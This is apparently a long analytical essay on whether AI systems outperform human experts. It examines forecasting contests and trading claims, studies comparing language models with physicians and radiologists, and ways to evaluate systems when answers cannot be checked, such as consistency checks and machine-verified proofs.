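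According to *Hindustan Times*, the people who enter these contests aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls the recent tournaments "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", even though the forecaster who wrote it works with Preseen and has reason to celebrate them. Some human forecasters also already use AI for research, so the contests don't strictly compare AI with unaided humans.

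### General-purpose models and forecasting systems

Most of the systems near the top are more elaborate than a chatbot prompted for a probability. A typical system uses one or more general-purpose models to split up a question, search for news and data, and produce several forecasts, which software then combines. Cassi's system works this way, as did the winner of the spring bot tournament.

Metaculus tests general-purpose models with much less help. Its own bots run a news search, use a prompt of about thirty lines and combine five forecasts from the same model. In early 2025, one of these bots won the bot tournament. In spring 2026, the best of them, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.1, came 18th.

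Metaculus attributes the change to better use of forecasting software. That is plausible, but the specialized bots also had newer models, which may explain some of the gap. Their developers could update the bots during the season, while Metaculus kept its own unchanged. In Metaculus's survey of developers, the ten highest-placed respondents all used GPT-5.2 or later, and nine used GPT-5.4.

Alexander cites a Metaculus finding that specialized software is worth about nine months of progress in the underlying models, but in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* he estimates about six. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI systems could pass its community's combined forecast by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. On the chart Alexander describes, general-purpose models were still approaching the community forecast in May. The best bot team's record therefore doesn't apply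 to an ordinary chatbot asked about the next election.

Funding seems to matter less. Jeffrey Liang, who built the AI system that won the summer Cup, estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. He finished ahead of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

### Trading profits

Several companies cite profits as evidence that their systems are accurate. *Hindustan Times* reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* identifies him as cofounder Theo Summer. Another company, FutureSearch, had made 6% since June on a $100,000 portfolio. Alexander also heard from a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%.

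Summer multiplied his stake by about 55,000. In a market with fair prices, any betting strategy has no more than about one chance in 55,000 of doing that. Luck would be a very poor explanation if he had been chosen in advance, but people heard about him because he did so well, with the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If a million people had taken equally risky bets at fair prices, as many as 18 might have succeeded by chance. Skill is the more likely explanation because Preseen's systems have also done well in contests that Metaculus scored, and those contests are better evidence of skill than his return is.

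Profit also depends on more than accuracy. Alexander points out that an AI system can search hundreds of markets a week for mistaken prices, which would take a person many hours. A trader also chooses which questions to bet on, and needs to be more accurate than the market price only on those. A system could therefore make money even if its credences were less accurate than those of superforecasters on most questions. FutureSearch's record, a 6% return over about three months, is too short to distinguish skill from luck without knowing how much the portfolio's value fluctuates.

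### The irreducible-error argument

In a passage that Alexander quotes, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when those humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They think such events have a high irreducible error, meaning error that remains because the events are partly random, and that people are already close to this limit. They consider chess different because human limitations matter much more there.

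The expected Brier score is the sum of (q − p)² and p(1 − p), where q is the forecaster's credence and p is the chance of the event given the best possible use of the available evidence. A forecaster can improve only the first term. Superforecasters had a score of about 0.039 on ForecastBench's market questions in April. If the irreducible part of that were 0.035, a perfect forecaster could beat them by only 0.004. If it were 0.015, a perfect forecaster could beat them by 0.024, which is more than the superforecasters' lead over the best AI system at the time. The dispute is about the size of the irreducible part, which nobody can observe directly or calculate from the score alone.

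A 2010 study that Daniel Reeves coauthored gives some indirect evidence that forecasting accuracy has a low ceiling. Prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on movies' box-office receipts. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander replies that leagues deliberately keep matches hard to predict. He adds that the markets' gain on sports was half as large as the gain from knowing the two teams' records, a gain nobody would call trivial. He thinks AI systems are about 70% likely to go far beyond the best human forecasters. His reply is good on sports, but neither sports nor movies are a close guide to elections and wars.

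The word "irreducible" is also difficult because the limit depends on what evidence counts as available, and AI systems can use evidence that people would rarely have time to find. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic from the website of Ethiopia's election board. Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could 60 days ahead. Much of what looked random to the regular forecasters was therefore predictable, and the same could be true of what now looks random to superforecasters.

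The results so far are consistent with the prediction. The pooled results for the spring and summer of 2026 make it unlikely that the bot team was ahead of the Pros by more than about two points, the difference between credences of 0.80 and 0.82. But only some of those questions were geopolitical, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't define "meaningfully". The bot team's score rose from −20 to about −1, then didn't detectably change for a season. A ceiling near the human level would produce this pattern, but two seasons are too few to distinguish a ceiling from a pause or noise.

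The systems' present faults are a reason to expect further improvement. According to *Telling the Future*, they sometimes misapply probability, become overconfident or fail to open web pages that people can read. If they are already about level with the Pros despite these faults, correcting the faults ought to put them ahead, unless the remaining error is irreducible. Alexander expects a decisive answer within about two years.

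### Which condition the systems meet

The table gives the position on the credence condition at the end of 2026, judged by average scores.

| Human comparison | Questions | Do the best AI systems have more accurate credences? |
|---|---|---|
| Typical entrants in the Metaculus Cup | Public events over a few months | Very probably |
| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | Dataset questions | Probably, if the difficulty adjustment is right |
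| Superforecasters' median, from 2024 | Market questions | Not shown; about level |
| Team of ten Pros | Mixed questions over a few months | Not shown; about level |
| Market prices | Market questions | Not shown |

These results cover ordinary questions about whether something will happen, mostly within months. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock-market crash would be if a certain party won the next election. Policymakers often need answers to such questions. Alexander also reports that the top human and AI forecasters have both underestimated AI progress every year, so matching superforecasters may be worth little on that subject.

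None of these comparisons includes hit rates, so it is unknown whether the correctness condition is met in any row. The AI systems had much more accurate credences than most Cup entrants, so they were probably also right more often. The systems and the Pros had nearly equal logarithmic scores, so either side could have had the higher hit rate. Metaculus could find out which did on its yes-or-no questions by counting, in the forecasts it already holds, how often each team gave the actual outcome a credence above 0.5.

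## Diagnostic studies comparing AI systems with physicians

Nearly all diagnostic studies report how often physicians and AI systems named the right disease, but few record how confident either was, so these studies are evidence mainly about the correctness condition. Forecasting contests have the opposite gap, since they record credences but rarely hit rates. In the diagnostic studies, AI systems have mostly done better than physicians on written cases and worse than radiologists on difficult images.

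### Written cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes write-ups of difficult cases for teaching, and researchers have long used them to test diagnostic programs. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 of these cases into an interactive exercise. The physician or AI system starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with access to the case file supplies the findings, and makes up plausible ones for tests the write-up doesn't mention. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if the patient's treatment would be largely the same.

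Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One proposes diseases, one chooses tests, one looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, one objects to needless expense, and one checks for mistakes. The human baseline was 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience.

| Who diagnosed | Hit rate | Average cost per case |
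|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, an OpenAI reasoning model | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator using o3, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator using o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The best physician was right on 41% of cases. The orchestrator's lead doesn't come from ordering more tests, since it spent less than the physicians did in its cheaper setting. The physicians saw only the 56 most recent of the 304 cases used for the AI figures, but the AI systems tended to do better on those 56. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation for the lead. Grading errors seem to have been rare. When Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 diagnoses, they disagreed with the grading model on five, and in four of those they thought it had been too strict.

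The choice of human baseline matters much more. All 21 physicians were generalists, and 17 of them worked in primary care, where a doctor would normally refer such a patient to a specialist. They spent about 12 minutes on each case and couldn't use search engines or other online sources, because the answers are online. Nori and colleagues acknowledge these limits and ask whether it would be fairer to compare the AI with a whole hospital team. Their test couldn't make that comparison properly, because the answer key is the diagnosis published by the hospital that treated the patient, so that hospital's own team would automatically score 100%.

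The test also includes no healthy patients and none with harmless complaints. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone might do well on it but be dangerous in a family practice. The study does support the conclusion that the orchestrator is much more likely to be right than a generalist working alone, from memory, on a difficult case. If the orchestrator's hit rate of 79.9% and the generalists' 19.9% applied to the same cases, the orchestrator would be right in at least 80% of the cases where only one of the two was right, however their mistakes overlapped.

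In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (*Science*, 2026), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues tested another OpenAI reasoning model, o1-preview, on 143 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They gave it each case all at once and asked for a list of possible diagnoses. Its first suggestion was correct in 52% of cases, and the correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 78.3%. The figure rises to 97.9% if suggestions that were very close or merely helpful also count. Because the hit rate depends so heavily on what counts as a hit, the 78.3% isn't comparable with the similar figures for Microsoft's system, which had to commit to one diagnosis.

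Microsoft's study was criticized because its physicians worked without their usual resources. Some of the other comparisons in the *Science* paper avoid this problem because they use data from earlier studies in which physicians could consult reference works and the internet, and some could also use GPT-4.

| Who answered | Five cases on what to do next (median score) | Six diagnostic cases (median score) |
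|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 89% | 97% |
| GPT-4 | 42% | 92% |
| Physicians with GPT-4 | 41% | 76% |
| Physicians with their usual resources | 34% | 74% |

The model's lead on decisions about what to do next is too large to attribute to chance. On the diagnostic cases, its estimated lead over physicians with their usual resources was 20 points, but the 95% interval, from −0.4 to 40.9, includes zero. The dozens of physicians who took part don't make up for there being only five or six cases, because a model may happen to be good at those few. The diagnostic scores also suggest that physicians made poor use of GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, yet physicians who had it did hardly better than those who didn't, much like the people in the experiment with Wikipedia statements.

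Brodeur and colleagues had physicians grade how well the model and attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) wrote up their reasoning on 20 teaching cases, each in four stages. The model got a perfect grade on 78 of 80 write-ups, and the attending physicians on 28 of 80. But the model wasn't significantly better than the attending physicians at including the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss in its lists of possible diagnoses. An excellent write-up is evidence that a system communicates well, but much weaker evidence that it is more often right.

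Performance also varies with the stage of diagnosis. In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) tested 21 models on 29 standardized cases. The models were consistently weakest at differential diagnosis (listing the diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms) and better at the final diagnosis. A test that supplies all the findings at the start may therefore make a system look more capable than it would be with a new patient.

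### Emergency patients

Published cases have already been edited to leave out irrelevant details. For a more realistic test, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 76 randomly selected patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model o1 and two attending physicians each gave a second opinion at three stages, using only the records available at the time. The table shows how often each gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

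| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage by a nurse | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Examination by an emergency physician | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model led the better physician by nine patients at triage, eight after the examination and two at admission. The paper reports significant differences at the first two stages only. Two other attending physicians graded the answers without knowing which came from a model, and they usually said they couldn't tell. Their initial grades agreed on only 54% of answers, so a lead of two patients is very weak evidence that the model was better at admission.

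*Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, reports that the two graders made the answer key by reading each patient's entire record, including follow-up visits, and agreeing on a final diagnosis. This is better than an opinion formed on the day, since later events often reveal what was wrong with the patient. But the answer key is still expert opinion, so it could favor the two physicians in the test if the graders share their misconceptions.

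According to the same account, both physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and neither met the patients. From the second stage on, the records included the treating doctors' reasoning, and at admission they included the doctors' assessment and plan. The gap may have almost closed by then because o1 and the two physicians could all read what the treating doctors thought. The study therefore shows that o1 made better use of early records than two internists did. It doesn't compare o1 with the doctors who examined the patients, and it includes only patients whom the hospital admitted. The *Science* paper describes the experiment as a proof of concept, and its title no longer includes the word "superhuman".

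*Performance evaluation of large language models*, a Chinese study, reports a similar result. It compared five models with 15 physicians, using the records of 154 emergency patients from early 2025. The physicians got the main diagnosis right in 77.5% of cases, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-V3 and 86% for both GPT-4o and Grok 3. These physicians did work in emergency medicine, but they were at the start of their careers.

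The outcome of a comparison between AI and physicians can depend on the physician's seniority. *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* tested three models on prenatal diagnosis. An attending physician answered 80% of questions correctly, fewer than any of the models. A more senior chief physician did better than the attending physician and clearly outperformed the models on questions that required reasoning. With only one person at each level, the study can't separate the effect of seniority from differences between two individuals. But it could be accurately cited as a case of AI beating a specialist or of a specialist beating AI.

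### Difficult images

Radiologists have done much better against general-purpose models. For *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans of difficult cases. Two radiologists chose images that were enough on their own for a single clear diagnosis. Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five AI models each gave one diagnosis per image, and partly correct answers earned half a point.

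| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Trainees | 45% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% |
| o3 | 23% |
| Grok 4 | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% |

Radiologists picked the cases to separate experts from novices, so the scores are weak evidence of performance on routine scans. The scores also don't apply to systems trained for a single task, such as finding nodules. Still, the 53-point gap between the radiologists and the best model is far too large to be due to chance, even with 50 images.

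A later model, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 57% within three months, according to *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Whether it surpassed the trainees is unclear. The original paper reports an overall score of 45% for them, but its separate figures for X-rays, CT and MRI (53%, 57% and 58%) average about 56%. If the separate figures are right, Gemini was only level with the trainees. Either way, it was 26 points behind the radiologists.

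The same laboratory then released a larger test, RadLE 2.0, with 200 cases and 16 models. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that Gemini 3 Pro had the highest hit rate of any model, nearly matching the radiologists. The laboratory had announced a full scientific paper but not yet published it. It plans to keep adding models, so this ranking may not last.

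### Tests and everyday care

A consultation requires more than diagnosing a written case. The Decoder mentions two systems, MIRA and AMIE, that performed about as well as general practitioners in simulated consultations. A simulation tests whether a system asks useful questions, which a written case can't do, but it doesn't measure health outcomes in real patients.

The human baseline may change once physicians use a system every day. In a Polish observational study from 2025, also reported by The Decoder, doctors who regularly used AI during colonoscopies found precancerous growths in 22.4% of examinations without it, down from 28.4% before they began using AI. An observational study can't rule out other causes, such as a change in the patients. But if the doctors did get worse, that would account for part of any later gap between them and the system. A hospital that wants to know whether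 a system is superior should therefore measure its doctors' performance before introducing it.

Trials that randomly assign patients to care with or without AI avoid many of these problems, and Brodeur and colleagues call for such trials. These trials usually compare physicians who have the system with physicians who don't. A good result would justify using the system, but it wouldn't show that the system alone is superior, because the physicians may be correcting its mistakes.

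### Whether stated confidence tracks errors

Two of the comparisons above produced no usable credences. In the first RadLE test, the instructions told the models not to express any uncertainty. In Microsoft's orchestrator, one simulated doctor keeps a list of the three most likely diseases with a probability for each, and the panel commits to a diagnosis once its certainty passes a threshold. However, Nori and colleagues scored only the final diagnosis.

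A fair test would ask physicians and AI systems for a credence in each disease on the same list. Asking each side how confident it was in its own diagnosis would not have been enough, because the two would have been judging different statements. Suppose a physician is right on 20% of the cases and always has a credence of 0.2 in her diagnosis, while a system is right on 80% and always has a credence of 0.8. Both are perfectly calibrated and have a Brier score of 0.16. The physician scores as well as the system because she knows that her diagnoses are probably wrong.

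In one experiment, Brodeur and colleagues gave an AI system the same probability questions that 553 practitioners, most of them physicians, had already answered. The practitioners had estimated how likely a patient was to have a disease before a test, after a positive result and after a negative one. An expert panel had derived reference probabilities from the medical literature. The table gives the median estimates after a positive result.

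| Disease | Reference | o1-preview | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 46–65% | 94.9% | 95% |
| Breast cancer | 3–9% | 2.8% | 50% |
| Cardiac ischemia (poor blood supply to the heart) | 2–11% | 10.9% | 70% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–8.3% | 90% | 80% |

Across the twelve questions about these four diseases, the model's average error was 16 percentage points and the practitioners' was 31. The model was closer on eleven. Absolute error is a reasonable measure here because the target is a probability rather than 0 or 1, so exaggerating an estimate doesn't improve the score.

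Squaring these errors gives an estimate of how much they would add to the Brier score. If the middle of each reference range is the true chance, the model's median answers would add 0.089 on average and the practitioners' would add 0.144. More than two thirds of the model's total comes from its mistake about urinary tract infection. This is evidence that the model had more accurate credences than typical practitioners, but only on four diseases and if the panel's figures are right. Those figures are estimates from published research, and nobody checked them against what happened to these patients.

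RadLE 2.0 recorded confidence on a scale from 0 to 4 and allowed the answer "I don't know." A correct answer given with high confidence earned full points, a wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of a possible 2,000 points, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. The Decoder reports that several leading models made many wrong diagnoses with high confidence, so their stated confidence did not reliably indicate when they were wrong. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models trained specifically for medicine did worse, because they answered nearly every case and were often wrong.

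Because of the scoring, a model can almost match the radiologists' hit rate and still trail them. Suppose two readers are each right on 60% of the cases. One always answers with full confidence and scores 400. The other says "I don't know" on half of the cases she would have got wrong, answers the rest with full confidence, and scores 800. Among the models, Gemini 3 Pro had the best hit rate but not the best score.

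However, this isn't a proper scoring rule if lower confidence levels work the same way with smaller stakes. If a correct answer earns g points and a wrong one loses g, a reader with a credence of p expects to score g(2p − 1). She should then claim full confidence whenever p is above 0.5 and say "I don't know" whenever it is below. A reader who reported a credence of 0.6 as moderate confidence would expect fewer points than if she had claimed full confidence. The test is a good measure of whether a reader knows when to hand a case to someone else, which is what a hospital most needs to know about an unsupervised system, but a weaker measure of how close her credences are to the truth.

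### When a physician and a system disagree

Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) argue in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* that even if a hospital had all the missing data, it shouldn't settle disagreements between physicians and AI systems by asking which has more authority. They criticize three policies: deferring to the system, letting the physician overrule it, and calling in another physician whenever the two disagree.

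The main example is a 75-year-old patient with a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding. An imaginary AI system, PE-TER, recommends a full dose of blood thinners. The experienced Dr. Parker would rather give no treatment and watch the patient closely. PE-TER has compared the patient with many similar ones, while Dr. Parker has seen that the patient is stable and heard that the patient fears bleeding, so each has information the other lacks. Dr. Parker might reconsider and choose a short course of blood thinners, which would neither defer to PE-TER nor overrule it.

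Pozzi and colleagues use a preemptionist definition of authority, in which an authority's judgment replaces other evidence. They object to treating an AI system as the authority because its output usually has to be combined with other evidence about the patient. Treating the physician as the authority is no better, because it wastes what the system can add. They think that disagreements can have several sources, including differences in evidence, in how much weight it is given and in values, and that each source calls for its own response. A disagreement may also be useful because it reveals uncertainty that a confident physician would have missed.

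This is a convincing argument against preemption, but even if we reject preemption, it still matters who is better placed, because someone who combines two opinions has to weigh them by how often each is right. Such weighing works best when the sources are independent, and Pozzi and colleagues themselves suggest that physicians and AI systems are independent if they track different signs.

Some disagreements also concern matters of fact. The paper opens with a CT scan that a physician considers normal and an AI system flags as abnormal. Either there is an abnormality or there isn't, so a compromise between the two answers makes no sense, although an intermediate credence might. Pozzi and colleagues accept that a system's output can sometimes stand alone, as in detecting diabetic eye disease from images, but they call such cases exceptions. They may be right about medical decisions as a whole,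 but most treatment decisions depend on facts of this kind, and it helps to separate those facts from the rest of the decision.

The disagreement about blood thinners can be separated into a question of fact and a question of values. Suppose, with invented figures, that treating 100 patients like this one would prevent two serious clots. PE-TER estimates that it would also cause 1.5 major bleeds, and Dr. Parker estimates four. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, PE-TER's figure supports treatment and Dr. Parker's supports watching. Which figure is closer to the truth is a factual question that the hospital could investigate using the records of similar patients. Until it does, it matters who has estimated such risks better in the past. But if the patient considers a bleed twice as bad as a clot, 1.5 bleeds count as much as three clots, and both figures support watching. The patient's values would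 then settle what to do, whichever estimate was better.

They object to calling in another physician only when the physician and the system disagree, because the two may agree and both be wrong, which can strengthen the physician's confidence in a mistake. The estimates for urinary tract infection are an example. A practitioner who put the chance at 80% and consulted o1-preview would probably have seen an estimate near 90%, when the reference was at most 8.3%. Seeking second opinions only for disagreements makes sense if mistakes are independent, but where physicians and systems share a misconception, a hospital also needs to check a sample of the cases on which they agree.

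### The verdict by condition

| Task | Is the system more likely to be correct? | Does it have more accurate credences? |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases, against generalists without references | Yes, by a wide margin | Not tested |
| Early emergency records, against two internists | Probably | Not tested |
| Emergency records at admission, against the same internists | Not shown; about level with the better one | Not tested |
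| Probability of four common diseases, against ordinary practitioners | Not tested | Probably, if the reference figures are right |
| Difficult images, against radiologists | No, but the best model was close | Probably not, on an imperfect measure |

The positive results for the two conditions come from different questions, so together they don't show superiority on the demanding account. Of these tests, only RadLE 2.0 measured both conditions on the same cases, and the radiologists did better on both.

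## Questions whose answers cannot be checked

Forecasting contests and diagnostic studies can score both AI systems and human experts because someone eventually finds out the answers, or at least decides on them. This isn't possible for many important questions. The outcome may be decades away, like the number of colds Americans will catch in 2040. It may also be impossible to observe. If a judge keeps a suspect in jail, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed another crime, as Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr point out in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). People may also disagree about how to establish the answer, as they do in ethics.

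A superior system would be most valuable on questions whose answers experts can't check, because they may have no other way of getting those answers. When experts can check the answers, the system mostly saves them work. Both conditions of the demanding account still make sense wherever a correct answer exists, but on these questions nobody can directly count correct answers or score credences.

### Expert opinion as the answer key

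When answers cannot be checked, the usual substitute is to ask experts the same questions and score the system against their answers. A few errors in an answer key distort a comparison, but if the key consists of the experts' own opinions, a system cannot show that it is better than they are. For example, if a panel answers 100 yes-or-no questions and is right on 90, though nobody knows which 90, a system that is right on all 100 will score only 90 against the panel's answers.

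| System | Score against the panel | Questions it is really right on |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the panel, including its ten mistakes | 100 | 90 |
| Is always right | 90 | 100 |
| Avoids the panel's ten mistakes but makes five others | 85 | 95 |
| Repeats the panel's ten mistakes and makes 15 others | 85 | 75 |

When systems are scored by how often they agree with an expert panel, a system that copies the panel gets the top score, and two systems that differ by 20 points in accuracy can get the same score. If the panel is right on a share r of yes-or-no questions and the system agrees with it on a share m, the system's accuracy can be anywhere between m + r − 1 and 1 − |m − r|. Narrowing this range requires knowing which one is right when they disagree, and nobody can check that. Because r is also unknown here, the range itself can only be guessed.

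Cunningham (2023) writes in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* that many tests of AI systems use human labels as the truth, so people wouldn't know when a system had surpassed them. He also notes that on some tasks human judgment is the truth. A sentence means what the average reader takes it to mean, so a system can understand it better than one careless reader but not better than readers in general. Medical scans are different, because a tumor is either there or not, whatever the people who label the scan think.

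### How an imitator can surpass the people it imitates

Developers train language models largely to predict what people write. This might seem to rule out superiority, but Cunningham derives five ways in which an imitator can do better than the people it learned from:

- Noise: people's errors partly cancel out. If three people estimate a distance of 100 km as 80, 100 and 135 km, their average is off by 5 km, while they are off by about 18 km on average.
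- Specialization: people mostly write about what they know. If a hydrologist is right on 95% of questions about water and 60% of those about insects, and an entomologist is the reverse, a system that imitates each on their own subject is right on 95% of both.
- Interpolation: a system can combine what different people know and answer a question that lies between their fields, which none of them could answer.
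- Priors: a system may start from different assumptions about what patterns are likely, and so find a cycle in astronomers' observations that no astronomer has noticed.
- Tacit knowledge: people can often recognize a good answer without being able to produce one. A model trained on people's ratings of summaries wrote summaries that people preferred to human-written ones 70% of the time, although the human writers may have had different goals.

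Removing noise from people's answers and combining their specialized knowledge can make a system better than each individual, but not better than whoever knows most about each question. In the distance example, one of the three people was exactly right, so a system could at best match that person. To beat the best person on every question, a system would need interpolation, better priors or tacit knowledge. Cunningham could find no clear case of a language model outperforming people through better priors, and he describes the overall evidence for superhuman performance as unclear. His argument therefore establishes that a system trained to imitate people can outperform them, but not that any system has done so.

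A model that imitates people can also learn things that its answers don't show. Cunningham suggests that a model asked where Venus will be on a certain date might give the answer astronomers would give, even if they were wrong. Asked to complete a record of where observers saw Venus on that date, it might give the correct position. A model that imitates entomologists when asked about insects will also imitate astrologers when asked about astrology, and so repeat their mistakes.

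### Consistency checks

People can find some mistakes without knowing any of the correct answers. If a system gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the two probabilities is wrong, though nobody can tell which. Fluri and colleagues generalize this method. They find sets of questions whose true answers must be related in a known way, ask the system each question separately, and check whether its answers are related in that way.

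"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tests the chess program Leela Chess Zero. Turning the board around makes no difference in positions without pawns or castling, yet in 0.09% of 200,000 such positions it changed Leela's evaluation by more than 0.5 on a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a move, then put the chance at 0% once Black had made it. Leela still plays far better than any person, so an inconsistency proves that a system made a mistake but doesn't show that people would make fewer.

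Inconsistent credences contain a minimum amount of error that can be calculated without knowing the right answer. Suppose a system's credences in a statement and in its negation add up to 1 + δ. Subtracting δ/2 from each makes them consistent and lowers their average Brier score, a measure of error, by δ²/4, whether the statement is true or false. For two credences of 0.6, the score falls from 0.26 to 0.25. Consistent credences can still be inaccurate, since a system that gives a false statement a credence of 0.9 and its negation 0.1 has a Brier score of 0.81.

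Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, uses a theorem by Bruno de Finetti to make such checks complete. By the theorem, a set of credences fits the laws of probability if and only if no set of bets is sure to make money from someone who bets at the corresponding odds. A computer can search for the bets with the largest guaranteed profit, which is 10 cents per dollar staked against the two credences of 0.6. If no bets guarantee a profit, no further test of the same credences can find a violation of the laws of probability, though Andrews stresses that the credences may still be terrible.

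Consistency might still be a useful sign of accuracy if the two tend to go together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., 2024) compared models' results on ten consistency checks with the Brier scores they later earned. The most informative check tested conditional probabilities. If a party has a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of cutting taxes if it wins, the chance that it does both must be 20%. On one set of questions, violations of this rule had a correlation of 0.92 with worse Brier scores. On another set, violations of the simplest rule, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, had a correlation of −0.36, so models that broke it more tended to be more accurate. The sample of models was small, and stronger models may simply be both more consistent and more accurate.

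The connection between consistency and accuracy also weakens when developers aim for consistency directly. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's credences to satisfy some of the checks, neither its accuracy nor its results on the other checks reliably improved. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks. Fluri and colleagues had earlier found that prompting GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite cut serious violations of the negation rule from 10.9% to 2.9%, but serious disagreements between its answers to rewordings of the same question rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

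More recent systems still fail these checks. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) found many violations in a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, although *LLM-as-a-Prophet* had in 2025 described most models' grasp of mutually exclusive and nested outcomes as largely mature. One reason may be that they asked it each question separately, so it couldn't adjust one answer to fit another. They then compared ways of repairing its credences. Negative numbers in the table are improvements.

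| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations by sets of credences that should add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A specially trained model that reads the forecaster's reasoning on related questions | −9.3% | −86% |
| The average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| The nearest consistent credences | −2.8% | −100% |
| A language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% |

Two of the repairs removed every violation, but one of them made the forecasts less accurate. The most accurate repair left some violations. Without the forecaster's reasoning, that repair improved the Brier score by 2.7% instead of 9.3%, which suggests that most of the gain came from using evidence better rather than from making the forecasts consistent with each other.

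### Answers that are easy to verify

Some answers are hard to find but easy to verify. It takes a while to find two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051, but anyone can check that 83 × 97 works. The same can be true of mathematical proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean, checks whether every step of a formal proof follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the proof passes, the theorem is true, regardless of how the AI system found the proof or how poor its record is.

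A mathematician with a machine-checked proof hardly needs to defer to the system that produced it, because the proof is her reason for accepting the theorem. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the question she meant to ask. If the statement accidentally leaves out the difficult cases, the proof may be correct but answer an easier question. Someone still has to read the statement, though that is usually much less work than reading the proof.

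Verified proofs establish individual answers more firmly than any track record could, but they are weaker evidence of how often the system is right. Suppose a system claims to have settled 1,000 questions and gives valid proofs for 300 of them. Between 30% and 100% of its answers are correct. The other 700 are probably harder to prove, so the 300 are not a representative sample of the whole set.

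Solving open problems is also a biased comparison with experts, because an open problem is by definition one that they have failed to solve. Suppose experts have solved 900 of 1,000 problems. A system that can solve five of the other 100 but only 700 of the 900 has done something no expert has, yet it still trails them by 705 to 900. A fair test would give both sides new problems. Researchers could also test the credence condition by recording each side's credence in every statement beforehand and scoring those credences if someone later proves or refutes the statement.

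Few answers outside mathematics and programming can be checked as decisively as those within them. A blood test can sometimes confirm a rare diagnosis that no doctor had considered. But when people disagree about the premises behind a forecast for 2040 or a moral judgment, no program can check whether it follows from agreed premises.

### Waiting for the outcome

People can check a forecast by waiting for the outcome. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asked two AI forecasters whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040, the goal of a new philanthropic project. FutureSearch's system gave a 7% chance and Preseen's gave 8.8%, while a human superforecaster gave between 5% and 10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same published evidence.

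The outcome in 2040 will be very weak evidence of which system was the better forecaster. If the rate doesn't halve, their Brier scores will be 0.005 and 0.008. It takes many questions to tell good forecasters from bad ones when the probabilities are this low. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 30 unrelated events a 1% chance and another gives each a 10% chance. If 1% is right, there is a 74% chance that none of the events will happen, and if 10% is right, there is a 4% chance. A long run of such questions would show which system was better, but only after everyone had stopped using both.

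A forecast can also affect its own outcome. If donors abandon the project because a system gave it a 7% chance, its failure will look like evidence that the system was right. Fluri and colleagues mention this problem as a limitation of their method.

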